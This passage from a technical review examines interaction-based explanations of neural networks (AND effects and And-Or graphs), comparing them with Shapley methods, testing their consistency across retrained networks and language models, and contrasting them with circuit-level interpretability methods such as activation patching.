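The table shows their results for five-layer networks. It also gives the same measure for the earlier example with three inputs, whose effects were 1 for $a$, 2 for {b, c} and 2 for {a, b, c}. Occlusion gives each variable the drop in score when it alone is masked. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the score back through the network's layers, so it can't be applied to the example.

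| Method | Three-input example | TV news | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND effects | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹² | 8.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Shapley-Taylor index, k = 2 | 0.17 | 182.0 | 34.7 |
| Shapley values | 2.3 | 125.5 | 55.6 |
| LRP | – | 317.6 | 155.1 |
| Occlusion | 22.5 | 1,386.2 | 638.7 |
| Shapley interaction index | 12 | 6,231.2 | 2,726.1 |

Theorem 1 guarantees that the AND effects have zero error for any function, including the die rolls, so their lower error follows from how they are defined. The mean squared error of 9.4 × 10⁻¹² corresponds to a typical error of about three millionths, which is probably due to computer rounding.

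The comparison is also uneven. For the census data, there are 12 Shapley values but 4,096 effects in the complete list. Shapley interaction indices generally do not add up to the score. In the example, they total 12 for the complete input instead of 5. A fairer test would give every method the same number of terms, for example by comparing the best 12 AND patterns with the 12 Shapley values.

### Functions with known patterns

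Ren and colleagues also tested their method on functions whose patterns they knew. One is the formula mentioned earlier,

$$y=x_1x_3+x_3x_4x_5+x_4x_6$$

where every variable is 0 or 1. If all the inputs are 1, the true patterns are {1, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 6}.

If a function has $m$ true patterns, the test compares them with the $m$ strongest patterns that a method finds. The overlap is the number of patterns in both lists divided by the number in at least one. A method that found two of the three patterns above and one wrong one would score 2/4, or 0.5.

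| Functions or networks | AND effects | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | Shapley-Taylor, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of products | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Formulas from the paper on absence states | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Five-layer networks trained on And-Or rules | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| The same with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The perfect result for sums of products follows from two axioms that Ren and colleagues prove, interaction distribution and linearity. With 0 as the masking value, the method must return the original formula, so the test is a useful check of the software, but only a software error could make the method fail it.

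The other indices were unlikely to do well on this test. With $k=2$, the Shapley-Taylor index never assigns a value to a group of three variables, so it can't find {3, 4, 5}. The Shapley interaction index can find it, but it also assigns nonzero values to parts of patterns. For the function $x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_1x_4$, it ranks $x_1$ alone first, with a value of 1.5, ahead of the true pairs, which each have a value of 1.

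The last two rows are a better test because the networks had to learn the functions from data. The researchers wrote And-Or functions with patterns they had labelled by hand, trained networks to reproduce the functions' outputs, and treated each function's patterns as the true patterns of the network trained on it. Results slightly below 1 are not surprising, because a trained network only approximates its function, and small errors in its scores can rank a false pattern above a weak true one. If every function had ten patterns, an average of 0.97 would mean that about one function in six had one wrong pattern.

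Some of the missing overlap may come from the labels rather than from errors in the method. If a network learned a slightly different rule from the one in the label, a correct extraction would disagree with the label. The labels also depend on how the rule is written. Expressing "a or b" takes three AND patterns, so a method that finds only AND patterns can match the label only if the label lists all three.

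These tests avoid the strange inputs that masking creates in real data, such as a face with a grey square instead of a nose. If the inputs are all 0 or 1 and masking sets them to 0, every masked input is an ordinary input for the rule, and the network may have seen many of them in training. High overlap on artificial rules is therefore good evidence that the extraction tolerates small errors in a network's scores, but weak evidence that it works on photographs.

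### Training the same network twice

If a pattern represents something a network learned about its task, a second network trained on the same data should probably have it too. Ren and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights, and compared all effects on the same inputs with the Jaccard similarity:

$$J=\frac{\sum_{S}\min(|w_S|,|w'_S|)}{\sum_{S}\max(|w_S|,|w'_S|)}$$

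where $w_S$ and $w'_S$ are the effects in the two networks. $J$ is 1 if all effects have the same absolute size in both networks and 0 if no pattern has an effect in both. In each cell below, the first number is for normal training and the second for adversarial training.

| Network | TV news | Census | Bike rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.63 | – |
| Five layers | 0.37 → 0.63 | 0.25 → 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.47 |
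| Five layers with skip connections | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.45 |

The similarities for normally trained five-layer networks are low. If two networks have the same total strength of effects, a $J$ of 0.25 means that they share only about 40% of that strength, and a $J$ of 0.38 means about 55%. Someone who explained a census prediction, retrained the network and explained the same prediction again should expect a very different list of effects.

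Even these numbers may make the method look better than it is. The measure ignores signs, so an effect of 2 in one network and −2 in the other counts as a perfect match. It can also be well above zero by chance. If all the effects in both networks were independent draws from the same bell curve, $J$ would be about 0.41. If instead one pattern in twenty had an effect of 1 and the rest had none, $J$ would be only 0.03 by chance. Shuffling the effects among patterns of the same order and recomputing $J$ would give the right baseline, but the published comparison did not include this control.

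A low similarity makes it harder to claim that the patterns are knowledge any good network would extract from the data. It does not prove that the extraction is wrong, since two networks can be equally accurate and still respond differently to masked inputs.

Adversarial training raised the similarity in every comparison, though by only 0.01 for two-layer networks on the TV news data. Ren and colleagues conclude that it makes different networks encode common patterns. This may be because it makes the networks simpler, and simple functions have fewer ways to differ. The loss of accuracy on the census and bike data fits this explanation.

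Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, report much better agreement between networks. Mingjie Li was joint first author of the And-Or graph paper with Jie Ren, and the new paper asks whether the effects in that paper could be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. Li and Zhang counted how many of one network's salient patterns were also salient in a second network with different starting weights or a different architecture. A pattern was salient in the second network if its effect was at least 5% of the strongest one. For the first network, they raised this threshold in steps from 5% to 30%.

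The proportion found in both networks rose with the threshold, within a range of 0.5 to 0.95. Random pattern sets of the same size usually overlapped by less than 0.05. This was a proper control, but a stricter one would have drawn random patterns of the same orders. If both networks mostly use single variables and pairs, they will share many of these even if they learned different things.

The results are compatible with the low Jaccard similarities because Li and Zhang count a pattern as shared even if its effect is five times larger in one network, while $J$ falls with every difference in effect size and includes all the weak patterns. So the strongest patterns usually recur after retraining, but their exact effects may not. The strongest pattern in one network's parse graph may be only the tenth strongest in another's.

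### The same patterns in other inputs

Patterns can also recur across inputs. If every photograph of a face with glasses gave an unrelated set of patterns, the patterns would look like noise, even though each graph matched its own scores.

Li and Zhang test the extracted patterns by counting how often each one is salient across inputs of one class and putting the most frequent into a "dictionary". They then measure the average share of an input's salient patterns that are in the dictionary. In their experiments, dictionaries of 30 to 100 patterns usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient patterns.

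Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with AND and OR interactions. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in 50 photographs of faces with glasses from the CelebA collection. It covered 68.7% in 100 motorbikes, given to the network as point clouds, from the ShapeNet collection of 3D models.

Both tasks have nine hand-labelled parts, which allow 1,022 interactions, not counting the constant. A random dictionary of 100 would cover about 10%. That baseline is too low, because the researchers chose the dictionary from the same inputs they tested it on. If each face had 40 salient interactions picked at random, the 100 most frequent would cover about 24%. The real coverage is far above both figures.

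But a dictionary of 100 entries can hold every single part and every pair of parts, as both AND and OR interactions, since these take up only 90 entries. If most salient interactions involve one or two parts, high coverage is almost automatic. To rule this out, one would have to test how well the dictionary covers larger interactions, or build it from half the faces and test it on the other half.

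The choice of inputs also helps test the patterns. For tic-tac-toe, Li and Zhang used only boards won by filling the middle row. These boards are all wins for the same reason, so a good network should use the same pattern for each. Testing boards with different winning rows would be more informative, because the patterns should differ.

A recurring pattern should also push the score in the same direction each time. To measure this, Li and Zhang take all the inputs of a class in which a pattern is salient and calculate the share in which its effect has the more common sign. The average, weighted toward more frequent patterns, was usually above 0.8. For example, the pattern of light, front wheel and middle frame had a positive effect in all five motorbike samples they show.

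The lowest possible score is 0.5, but rare patterns score higher than that on average even if their signs are random. A pattern that is salient in only one input always scores 1, and one that is salient in two inputs averages 0.75 with random signs. For a pattern that is salient in hundreds of inputs, a score of 0.8 would be strong evidence of a consistent effect.

### Noisy data and shortcuts

The best evidence in Li and Zhang's paper comes from networks that should fail these tests. They trained networks to predict an indoor location from wireless signal strength, but gave some of the training examples random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. As the share of random labels grew, dictionaries covered fewer of the salient patterns and the signs of the effects became less consistent.

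Noise in the inputs had the same result. The researchers replaced each training input $x$ with

$$(1-\delta)\,x+\delta\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\delta$ sets its strength. Coverage and consistency both fell as $\delta$ increased.

The recurrence tests detect these differences, which output matching would have missed. The tests therefore measure something about training that the algebra does not guarantee.

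In a third experiment, Li and Zhang made the task of distinguishing birds from backgrounds too easy by colouring all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red. A network can then classify an image by colour, without combining the image's parts. In networks trained on these images, patterns of more than two image patches usually made up a small share of the total strength. This change is in the expected direction, so the effects reflect at least this broad difference in how networks solve a task.

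The experiments compare whole networks, so they do not show that any particular pattern is right. A network whose patterns are highly consistent on average can still have some that are artefacts of masking.

### Training on different photographs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether patterns carry over to a network trained on different data. They split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, in half and trained a VGG-16 network on each half. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also salient in the second, with the same sign.

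More than 70% of the strength of first-order interactions carried over, compared with only 32.75% for sixth-order interactions. For positive interactions, 42.7% of the strength carried over, compared with 31.6% for negative ones.

This decline has at least two causes besides learning. Errors in the scores produce larger errors in higher-order effects, so these effects would be less repeatable even if both networks had learned the same thing. Chance agreement also falls with order. Ten image blocks, the number used in the paper's other photograph experiments, give only ten first-order patterns but 210 sets of six blocks. If all ten blocks were salient in both networks and the signs were random, about half of the first-order strength would carry over by chance. For order 6, chance agreement should be much lower unless a large share of the sets is salient. The 32.75% may therefore be stronger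 evidence of common learning than the 70%.

The experiment also lacks a second network trained on the first half of the data. Networks can differ considerably after retraining on identical data, so some patterns may have failed to carry over because of different starting weights rather than different photographs.

A pattern that carries over from one network to another can still be wrong. Two networks that recognise ships by the surrounding water will share that pattern, and both will fail on a ship in dry dock.

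The researchers also followed a VGG-16 network through 256 passes over its training data. At first, medium- and high-order interactions weakened while low-order ones strengthened. Later, when the network began to overfit (adapt to peculiarities of its training examples that don't help with new ones), medium- and high-order interactions steadily strengthened. In the separate network trained on half the data, first- and second-order interactions already dominated after eight passes.

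This fits the carry-over results, because the interactions that grow during overfitting are of the orders that carry over least. It also agrees with the experiment on random labels, in which memorising produced less consistent patterns. But the timing is only an association, as Zhang and colleagues say. Training changes many things about a network at once, and the study doesn't remove the late high-order interactions to see whether accuracy on new photographs improves.

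### Agreement between language models

The comparison is harder for language models because they differ in architecture and size as well as training. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. In both pairs, the models' interactions overlapped most at orders 1 and 2. Interactions of orders 8 to 10 were too rare for a firm conclusion.

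Lou and colleagues studied a larger group of open models on financial texts and Wikipedia articles. For each pair of models and each prompt, they chose one next token that both models ranked highly, and extracted the interactions behind its score in each model. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign in each.

Their main measure compares the net effect of the shared interactions, $v_{\text{shared}}$, with that of the others, $v_{\text{non}}$:

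$$\frac{|v_{\text{shared}}|}{|v_{\text{shared}}|+|v_{\text{non}}|}$$

Averaged over the financial texts, shared interactions accounted for between 60.99% and 77.46% of the scores for pairs of more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B. The share was lower for older or weaker models, such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B. Lou and colleagues conclude that advanced models may be converging on a common set of interactions. They write that these models derive more than two thirds of their scores from shared interactions, although the bottom of their reported range is below two thirds.

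Models had only 2 to 22 shared interactions per prompt, compared with 58 to 78 that were not shared. The percentage is still high because shared interactions tended to be stronger and mostly positive, while the others largely cancelled each other out.

Suppose the shared interactions add 3 to a score, and the others add 10 and subtract 9. The measure gives 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, even though the shared interactions account for only 3/22, or 14%, of the total strength. The 75% is correct for the net score on the complete prompt. But if someone masks a few words, the positive and negative interactions may no longer cancel, and the unshared ones could determine the result.

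Ten words allow 2,046 interactions, so two models with 80 random salient interactions each would share about three by chance, with matching signs for one or two of them. The lowest count, 2, is barely above this level, while 22 is far above it. If salient interactions tend to be low-order, more would match by chance, as with the dictionaries.

Choosing a token that both models rank highly is a sensible way to make sure that both explanations are about the same output, but it also makes agreement more likely and excludes continuations on which the models strongly disagree. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers only one token at a time and no large proprietary models. Even clear agreement could come from similar training texts, and would not show that there is one best way to predict a word.

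### Small changes to a prompt

All the tests described so far come from Quanshi Zhang's group in Shanghai, which developed the method, and none involved people trying to predict a network's behaviour from its graph. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* comes from Tongji University, but it isn't clearly independent, because its corresponding author, Wen Shen, appears to have co-authored the 2023 sparsity proof from Zhang's group.

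The study covers 50 open language models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC and MMLU. Each question appears in five templates with slightly different formatting. The words of the question and the answer options are the input variables, while the template stays unmasked. For every interaction that is salient under at least one of two templates, the study measures the relative change

$$\frac{|w-w'|}{(|w|+|w'|)/2}$$

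where $w$ and $w'$ are its effects under the two templates, after rescaling each set of effects to a common range. The result is 0 for no change, 0.67 if an effect doubles and 2 if its sign flips.

The average ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest average is a very large change, since it would correspond to effects growing or shrinking about 4.5-fold if every interaction kept its sign. When changing the template also changed the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size.

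The averages are high partly because the measure gives the maximum of 2 to any effect that changes sign, even if one of the two values is close to zero. Including interactions that are salient under only one template also brings in many that happened to be large once. The ranking of the models barely changed when the researchers varied the threshold for a salient effect, so these problems affect the absolute numbers more than the comparisons between models.

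Those comparisons suggest that some of the instability comes from the models themselves. Larger models had more stable interactions than smaller ones in the same series, and almost all models trained to follow instructions had more stable interactions than their base versions. Adding solved examples to the prompt also made interactions more stable. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, were less stable than ordinary models, even when a similar number of parameters was active. Models with more stable interactions also tended to give the same answer under different templates. The extraction procedure was the same for all of them, so it is unlikely to have produced these differences by itself.

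Differences in measurement mostly explain why this instability seems to conflict with the finding that different advanced models agree. The two seem to conflict because a model should resemble itself at least as much as it resembles another. Lou and colleagues require only that an interaction have the same sign and a salient effect in both models, and they weight interactions by their net contribution. The prompt study weights all salient interactions equally and penalises changes in size. A few strong interactions can therefore survive a change of model or template while dozens of weaker ones change completely.

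Low-order interactions were the most stable in the prompt study and high-order ones the least. The factors that reduced sensitivity also worked mainly on low orders, and the same held when the researchers paraphrased or reordered instructions for open-ended tasks. The paper attributes this to complex patterns being hard for models to learn stably. Part of the difference probably comes from the formula again, because a small shift in all the scores affects the calculation more for six words than for one. Researchers could measure how much comes from the formula by adding random noise of the same size to the scores under a single template and extracting the interactions again.

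## What the graph shows about internal reasoning

The tests in the previous section are evidence that the strongest patterns describe how a network's score responds to masking. Because these tests use only inputs and scores, they don't show whether the network combines the same parts internally.

### What "causal" refers to

Ren and colleagues call their patterns causal because the graph has the form of a *structural causal model*. In such a model, a formula calculates each variable from its direct causes, and setting one variable by hand changes everything that depends on it. Here the variables are the inputs (kept or masked), the patterns (on or off) and the score.

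The causal claim is sound for the inputs. The experimenter masks a word, leaves everything else unchanged and records the new score, so any change in the score must come from the masking. The claim doesn't extend to causes in the world, as in the earlier example of education and income.

The claim is weaker for the patterns. According to the graph, switching off "take it easy" while keeping all six words would lower the score by exactly the pattern's effect. No masked input can test this, because masking always removes a word too. A test would have to change something inside the network, and the extraction method doesn't identify anything there to change.

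In the PDF's abstract, Ren and colleagues write of "causal patterns" in a "causal graph", while in the version on the conference's web page they write "inference patterns" and "graphical model". The web version avoids confusion with causes in the world, but a reader could take "inference patterns" to mean steps in the network's reasoning, which masking inputs can't establish.

### Four programs with the same graph

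Suppose a program should output 1 if inputs $a$ and $b$ are both present, and 0 otherwise. With 1 for present and 0 for masked, here are four ways to do it:

| Program | Rule | Output for a = b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $ab$ | 0.25 |
| Thresholded sum | $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ | 0 |
| Subtraction | $a-\max(0,\,a-b)$ | 0.5 |
| Lookup table | find the row for $a$ and $b$ and read off the answer | no entry |

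All four programs give 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four masked inputs. The effect of {a, b} is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and all other effects are 0. Each program gets the same graph, with one And node over $a$ and $b$. However, one program multiplies, two add or subtract and apply a threshold, and one does no arithmetic.

The same argument applies to networks of any size, because the scores alone determine the patterns, coalitions and parse graphs when the masking values are fixed. If the analyst adjusts the masking values, two networks are sure to get the same graph only if their scores also agree on the extra inputs the search tries.

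The subtraction program could be a small neural network with one hidden unit, $\max(0,a-b)$, and a direct connection from $a$ to the output. The hidden unit is active only when $a$ is present without $b$. On the original input, the And node is on and the hidden unit is off, so the node can't represent that unit. Coalitions need not correspond to units either.

A network can also contain units that the graph omits. If one unit adds 2 to the score when $a$ and $b$ are both present and another subtracts 2, their effects cancel and the graph shows no pattern for $a$ and $b$ together, even though both units respond to this combination.

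A nonzero effect of {a, b} means that, somewhere between input and score, the network combines $a$ and $b$ by something other than addition.

This may happen as late as the final step. Take a classifier with three classes whose logits are 0, $2a$ and $2b$, so that no logit depends on both inputs. The log odds of the first class are

$$-\log\left(e^{2a}+e^{2b}\right)$$

This is −0.693 with neither input present, −2.127 with either one and −2.693 with both. The effect of {a, b} is −2.693 + 2.127 + 2.127 − 0.693 = 0.868. The graph therefore has a pattern containing a and b, although the classifier combines them only when it turns its logits into probabilities.

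### The case for patterns of the whole network

Zhang and colleagues argue that the entire network encodes a pattern, rather than a particular unit, and contrast this view with research on the roles of individual neurons and circuits. They think patterns may be more fundamental than neurons because patterns transfer between inputs and between models more than neurons do.

They also stress that their sparsity argument doesn't depend on any network architecture. The same method can therefore compare two networks that share no internal structure. Lou and colleagues add that a primitive pattern should explain the score accurately, be sparse and have a meaning people can interpret. They conclude that the interactions meet these requirements and provide a "compact functional approximation" to a language model's prediction.

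The comparison with neurons is unfair, though. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the twelfth unit of one network to match the twelfth unit of another. The input variables, by contrast, are the same words for every model. A fair comparison would first pair units that respond alike and then measure how well the pairs agree. Zhang and colleagues report transfer figures for interactions but none for neurons in their main text and methods.

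The claim that the whole network encodes a pattern is also hard to test. It is compatible with all four programs above, so it doesn't support one account of their internal steps over another.

Some papers go further, such as *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), which treats interactions between words as detailed inference patterns that "constitute the model's internal logic". In its example prompt, "I am a green hand means that I am a", the words "green" and "hand" together favour the answer "beginner". The paper gives the exact match on masked inputs as theoretical support, but that match holds for any function, including a lookup table, which produces its output just by finding a row.

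Zhang and colleagues call the interactions an "analytical lens" in their discussion, which supports a more modest reading. They also concede that the interactions are not fully equivalent to the network's function. The last column of the table above illustrates this with programs that agree on every masked input but give different outputs when both inputs are at half strength.

### Changing activations instead of inputs

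*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The field has no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description" (*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, 2026), so whether an And-Or graph counts as one depends partly on how the term is defined. In practice, the And-Or graph approach differs from many mechanistic studies, which change the network's internal activations and record what happens.

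The standard technique is *activation patching*. For example, the language model GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers run this prompt and a corrupted copy in which "Alice" replaces the second "John". They then copy one component's activation from the corrupted run into the normal run. If "Mary" becomes less likely, the component matters for the answer. A component may be an attention head, which moves information between words, or an MLP block, which processes each word position separately. The components and connections that account for a behaviour form a *circuit*.

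Copying corrupted activations into a normal run is called noising, and copying normal activations into a corrupted run is called denoising. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that each procedure misses a different kind of connection. They describe circuits as made of AND, OR and ADDER gates, in which one component receives signals from several others:

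| Gate | Corrupt one sender in a normal run | Restore one sender in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | the signal disappears | no change |
| OR | no change | the signal returns |
| ADDER | part of the signal disappears | part of the signal returns |

Noising alone can miss backup paths, just as masking one adjective at a time missed the interchangeable words in the film review. Chen and colleagues use both procedures and sort the connections by which procedure finds them. To check the sorting, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections from an AND gate had about the same effect as removing one, while removing one from an OR gate changed little.

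In the circuit for the "Mary" prompt, AND gates typically joined components with different functions, and OR gates joined components with the same function. These gates resemble the nodes of an And-Or graph, but their children are parts of the network that the researchers changed. The number of gates of each kind depends on the type of search. One type found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER gates, while another found far more ADDER gates.

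Adding denoising also made the circuits more repeatable. With one search method, 2,000-connection circuits found by noising alone differed between runs by about 195 more connections than those found with both noising and denoising.

*Attribution graphs* trace a single prompt through a network in finer detail. Researchers train a substitute for parts of the network, using units that are easier to interpret, and graph how strongly the active units influence each other and the output. Barez and colleagues discuss such "replacement models" as another way to find circuits. The substitute may reach the same output by different steps, so researchers have to confirm those steps by intervening in the original network.

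In *causal abstraction*, researchers start with a proposed algorithm and match each of its intermediate values to a group of units in the network. They then set each value and its matching units to what they would be on a different input. If the network's output still matches the algorithm's after every such replacement, their steps are causally aligned. An And-Or graph could serve as the proposed algorithm, with its patterns as the intermediate values, but researchers would first have to find units that match those patterns.

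### Many circuits for one behaviour

Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

One study found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. The units in a circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 valid ways on average. The study also tested two algorithms for XOR by exchanging intermediate values, and found 159 perfect matches between the algorithms and groups of units, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict each other.

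XOR has only one set of AND effects: 1 for each input and −2 for the pair. The thousands of internal explanations differ in which gates and units compute XOR. The And-Or graph avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't specify gates or units.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because fewer units were available to compute the same function in different ways.

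These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it can be useful if it lets people predict or control a network. By that standard, an And-Or graph is useful for predicting scores on masked inputs, but it doesn't identify anything inside the network to edit.

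Internal experiments can still rule out explanations that input masking can't. Forcing the hidden unit in the subtraction program to 1 while both inputs are present lowers the output from 1 to 0. The product program has no such unit, so the experiment distinguishes two programs with identical graphs.

### Interactions from layer to layer

One study from Quanshi Zhang's group, *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng et al., 2024), does use a network's internal layers. The researchers freeze a trained network and train a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations to do the network's original task. They run the masked inputs through the network, record each classifier's log odds, and extract AND and OR interactions in the usual way.

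To compare a layer with the final output, they divide the strength of each interaction into a part that both share, a part that the network later forgets and a part that is new in the final output. Suppose an image of a dog has these effects:

| Pattern | Middle layer | Final output | Shared | Forgotten | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {eye, nose} | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| {eye, mouth} | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

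Effects with opposite signs have no strength in common. In this example, the middle layer has half of the final strength (2 out of 4), a fraction Cheng and colleagues call completeness. Half of the middle layer's own strength (also 2 out of 4) disappears later, and they call this fraction redundancy.

The experiments covered image networks and two language models that classify film reviews. In most of these networks, the early and middle layers gained most of the final interactions along with many redundant ones, and the later layers mainly removed the redundant ones. High-order interactions often remained incomplete even in late layers.

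This comes closer to describing a mechanism than a graph of the final score does, because it indicates roughly how deep in the network a combination becomes available. But the effects are those of the added linear classifiers, which may rely on information that the network's later layers ignore. An interaction that Cheng and colleagues count as "forgotten" may never have influenced the final score. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that researchers who train classifiers on activations, a technique known as probing, need to consider carefully what the presence of information in a network proves.

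The conversion to log odds can also create interactions, as in the example with three logits. A classifier on an early layer might therefore show a pattern of two image patches even if no unit in that layer responds to both. Removing the relevant information from the layer and checking whether the final effect changes would help settle both questions.

### Networks made of And and Or nodes

For some networks, the graph is the computation. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, build networks whose units are AND and OR nodes from the start. Each weight represents the probability that one concept is necessary or sufficient for another. For an AND node with positive weights, and leaving aside an allowance for unobserved data, the probability that the node is on is

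$$c=\prod_i\left[1-A_i(1-c_i)\right]$$

Here $c_i$ is the probability that concept $i$ is present, and $A_i$ is the probability that it is necessary. A node for "green ball" might have a weight of 1 for "green" and "ball" and 0 for "heavy". If an object is certainly a ball and has a 70% chance of being green, the node gives 0.7 whether or not the object is heavy. A negative weight means the concept must be absent.

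Perreault and colleagues trained one of these networks to predict from finished tic-tac-toe boards whether × had won, and it recovered the rules of the game exactly. A rival network also had AND and OR nodes but added up their outputs in a final linear layer, and it spread the rules across its nodes in a way that was hard to read. The root of Ren and colleagues' graph is also a weighted sum, so the And nodes below it may not each represent a separate rule.

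An extracted graph can differ from the network's structure even when the network's logic is known. Suppose × wins by filling the middle row and the middle column, which share the centre square. If the score is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and masking empties a square, the AND effects are 1 for the row, 1 for the column and −1 for all five squares together. The network needs only an AND node for each line and an OR node above them. It has no node for the five squares, whose effect is only a correction that brings the total to 1, like the −1 in the film review.

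Building logic into a network restricts what the network can be. Perreault and colleagues tested their network on data tables and Boolean networks (systems of on-off variables), not on photographs or long texts. Replacing an existing classifier with a readable one also doesn't explain how the existing one works.

### One token in a long answer

For language models, Zhang and colleagues explain the log odds of one next token. A model that solves a problem step by step may write hundreds of tokens before its answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. With ten input variables, explaining every token of a 500-token response would take 500 graphs and 512,000 runs of the model, and researchers would still have to work out how the graphs relate to each other.

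Suppose a question asks how many pens are left when someone has three boxes of four pens and gives away two pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10, so the answer is" and then "10". If the variables are the words of the question and the written steps stay unmasked, masking "four" may hardly change the score for "10", because the model can copy "10" from those steps. The graph would then give "four" little weight, even though the answer depends on it.

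If the variables included the written steps, the earlier "10" could become the strongest pattern, which would explain how the model copies the number but not how it does the arithmetic. Letting the model write new steps for every masked question would capture more of the process, but the text before the answer would then differ from run to run, so the scores would no longer come from masked copies of a single input.

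Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, study whole answers by intervening in the model. They are a separate group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and they use "interactions" to mean patterns of information shared between attention heads over time, not Harsanyi dividends. In one type of experiment, they skip a layer only while the model processes the prompt and measure the effect on the tokens it generates later. A graph of one next-token score cannot represent this delayed effect.

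Heads in the middle layers were the most likely to combine information, while the outer layers mainly preserved it. Removing the heads that combined information reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks more than removing heads at random.

They also gave the model sequences that follow the same rule but use different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". The model's internal representations of such sequences were most alike in the middle layers, where the words themselves were also harder to recover. An And-Or graph of either sequence has that sequence's words at the bottom, so it can't show by itself that the model treats the two as cases of one rule.

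These interventions are coarse because removing a head can disrupt many functions at once. They locate a stage of processing that matters for reasoning but don't identify the steps of a particular solution.

### Linking a pattern to a component

An experiment could combine both approaches by applying the formula for an effect to internal activations. For a pair {a, b}, let $h$ be the activation of one component and calculate

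$$d=h(ab)-h(a)-h(b)+h(\emptyset)$$

If the component only adds up separate responses to $a$ and $b$, $d$ is 0. Otherwise, subtracting $d$ from the component's activation while both inputs are present removes its joint response and keeps its separate responses. If the component carries the whole pattern, the score should then fall by the pattern's effect.

The method distinguishes two of the programs that had the same graph:

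| Internal quantity | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction: hidden unit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Thresholded sum: before the threshold | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Thresholded sum: after the threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the subtraction program, removing $d$ changes the hidden unit from 0 to 1 and the output from 1 to 0. This drop in the output is the effect of {a, b}, so the hidden unit encodes that pattern even though it is off when the pattern is on. In the thresholded sum, the joint response appears only at the threshold.

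For the review "it's just not very smart", the experiment could test the pattern {not, smart}, whose effect was −13.481:

1. Run the network with neither word, each word alone and both words, keeping the rest of the sentence masked. Calculate $d$ for every component.
2. In the run with both words, subtract $d$ from one component at a time. If the component carries the pattern, the score should rise by about 13.5.
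3. Add $d$ to the same component in a run where "smart" is masked. The score should fall by about 13.5. This step can reveal backup components, which step 2 would miss if another component does the same job.
4. Make random changes of the same size as a control, and recompute the effects of the other patterns. A component specific to {not, smart} should leave them nearly unchanged.
5. Repeat the test with the full sentence, other masking values and other sentences that contain "not" and "smart". This guards against a mechanism that exists only on unnatural masked inputs.

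Earlier components pass any joint response they form on to later ones, so the researcher should look for the earliest components that account for the effect. Several sets of components may meet this criterion, as in the XOR networks, and the experiment's report should then list them all.

If a few components pass every step, the And node has a physical counterpart in the network. If the effect disappears only after small changes to a large share of the components, that would be the first direct evidence for Zhang and colleagues' view that a pattern belongs to the network as a whole. If no change can remove the effect without also disturbing many other patterns, {not, smart} is probably not a separate unit in the network, however large its effect on the score.
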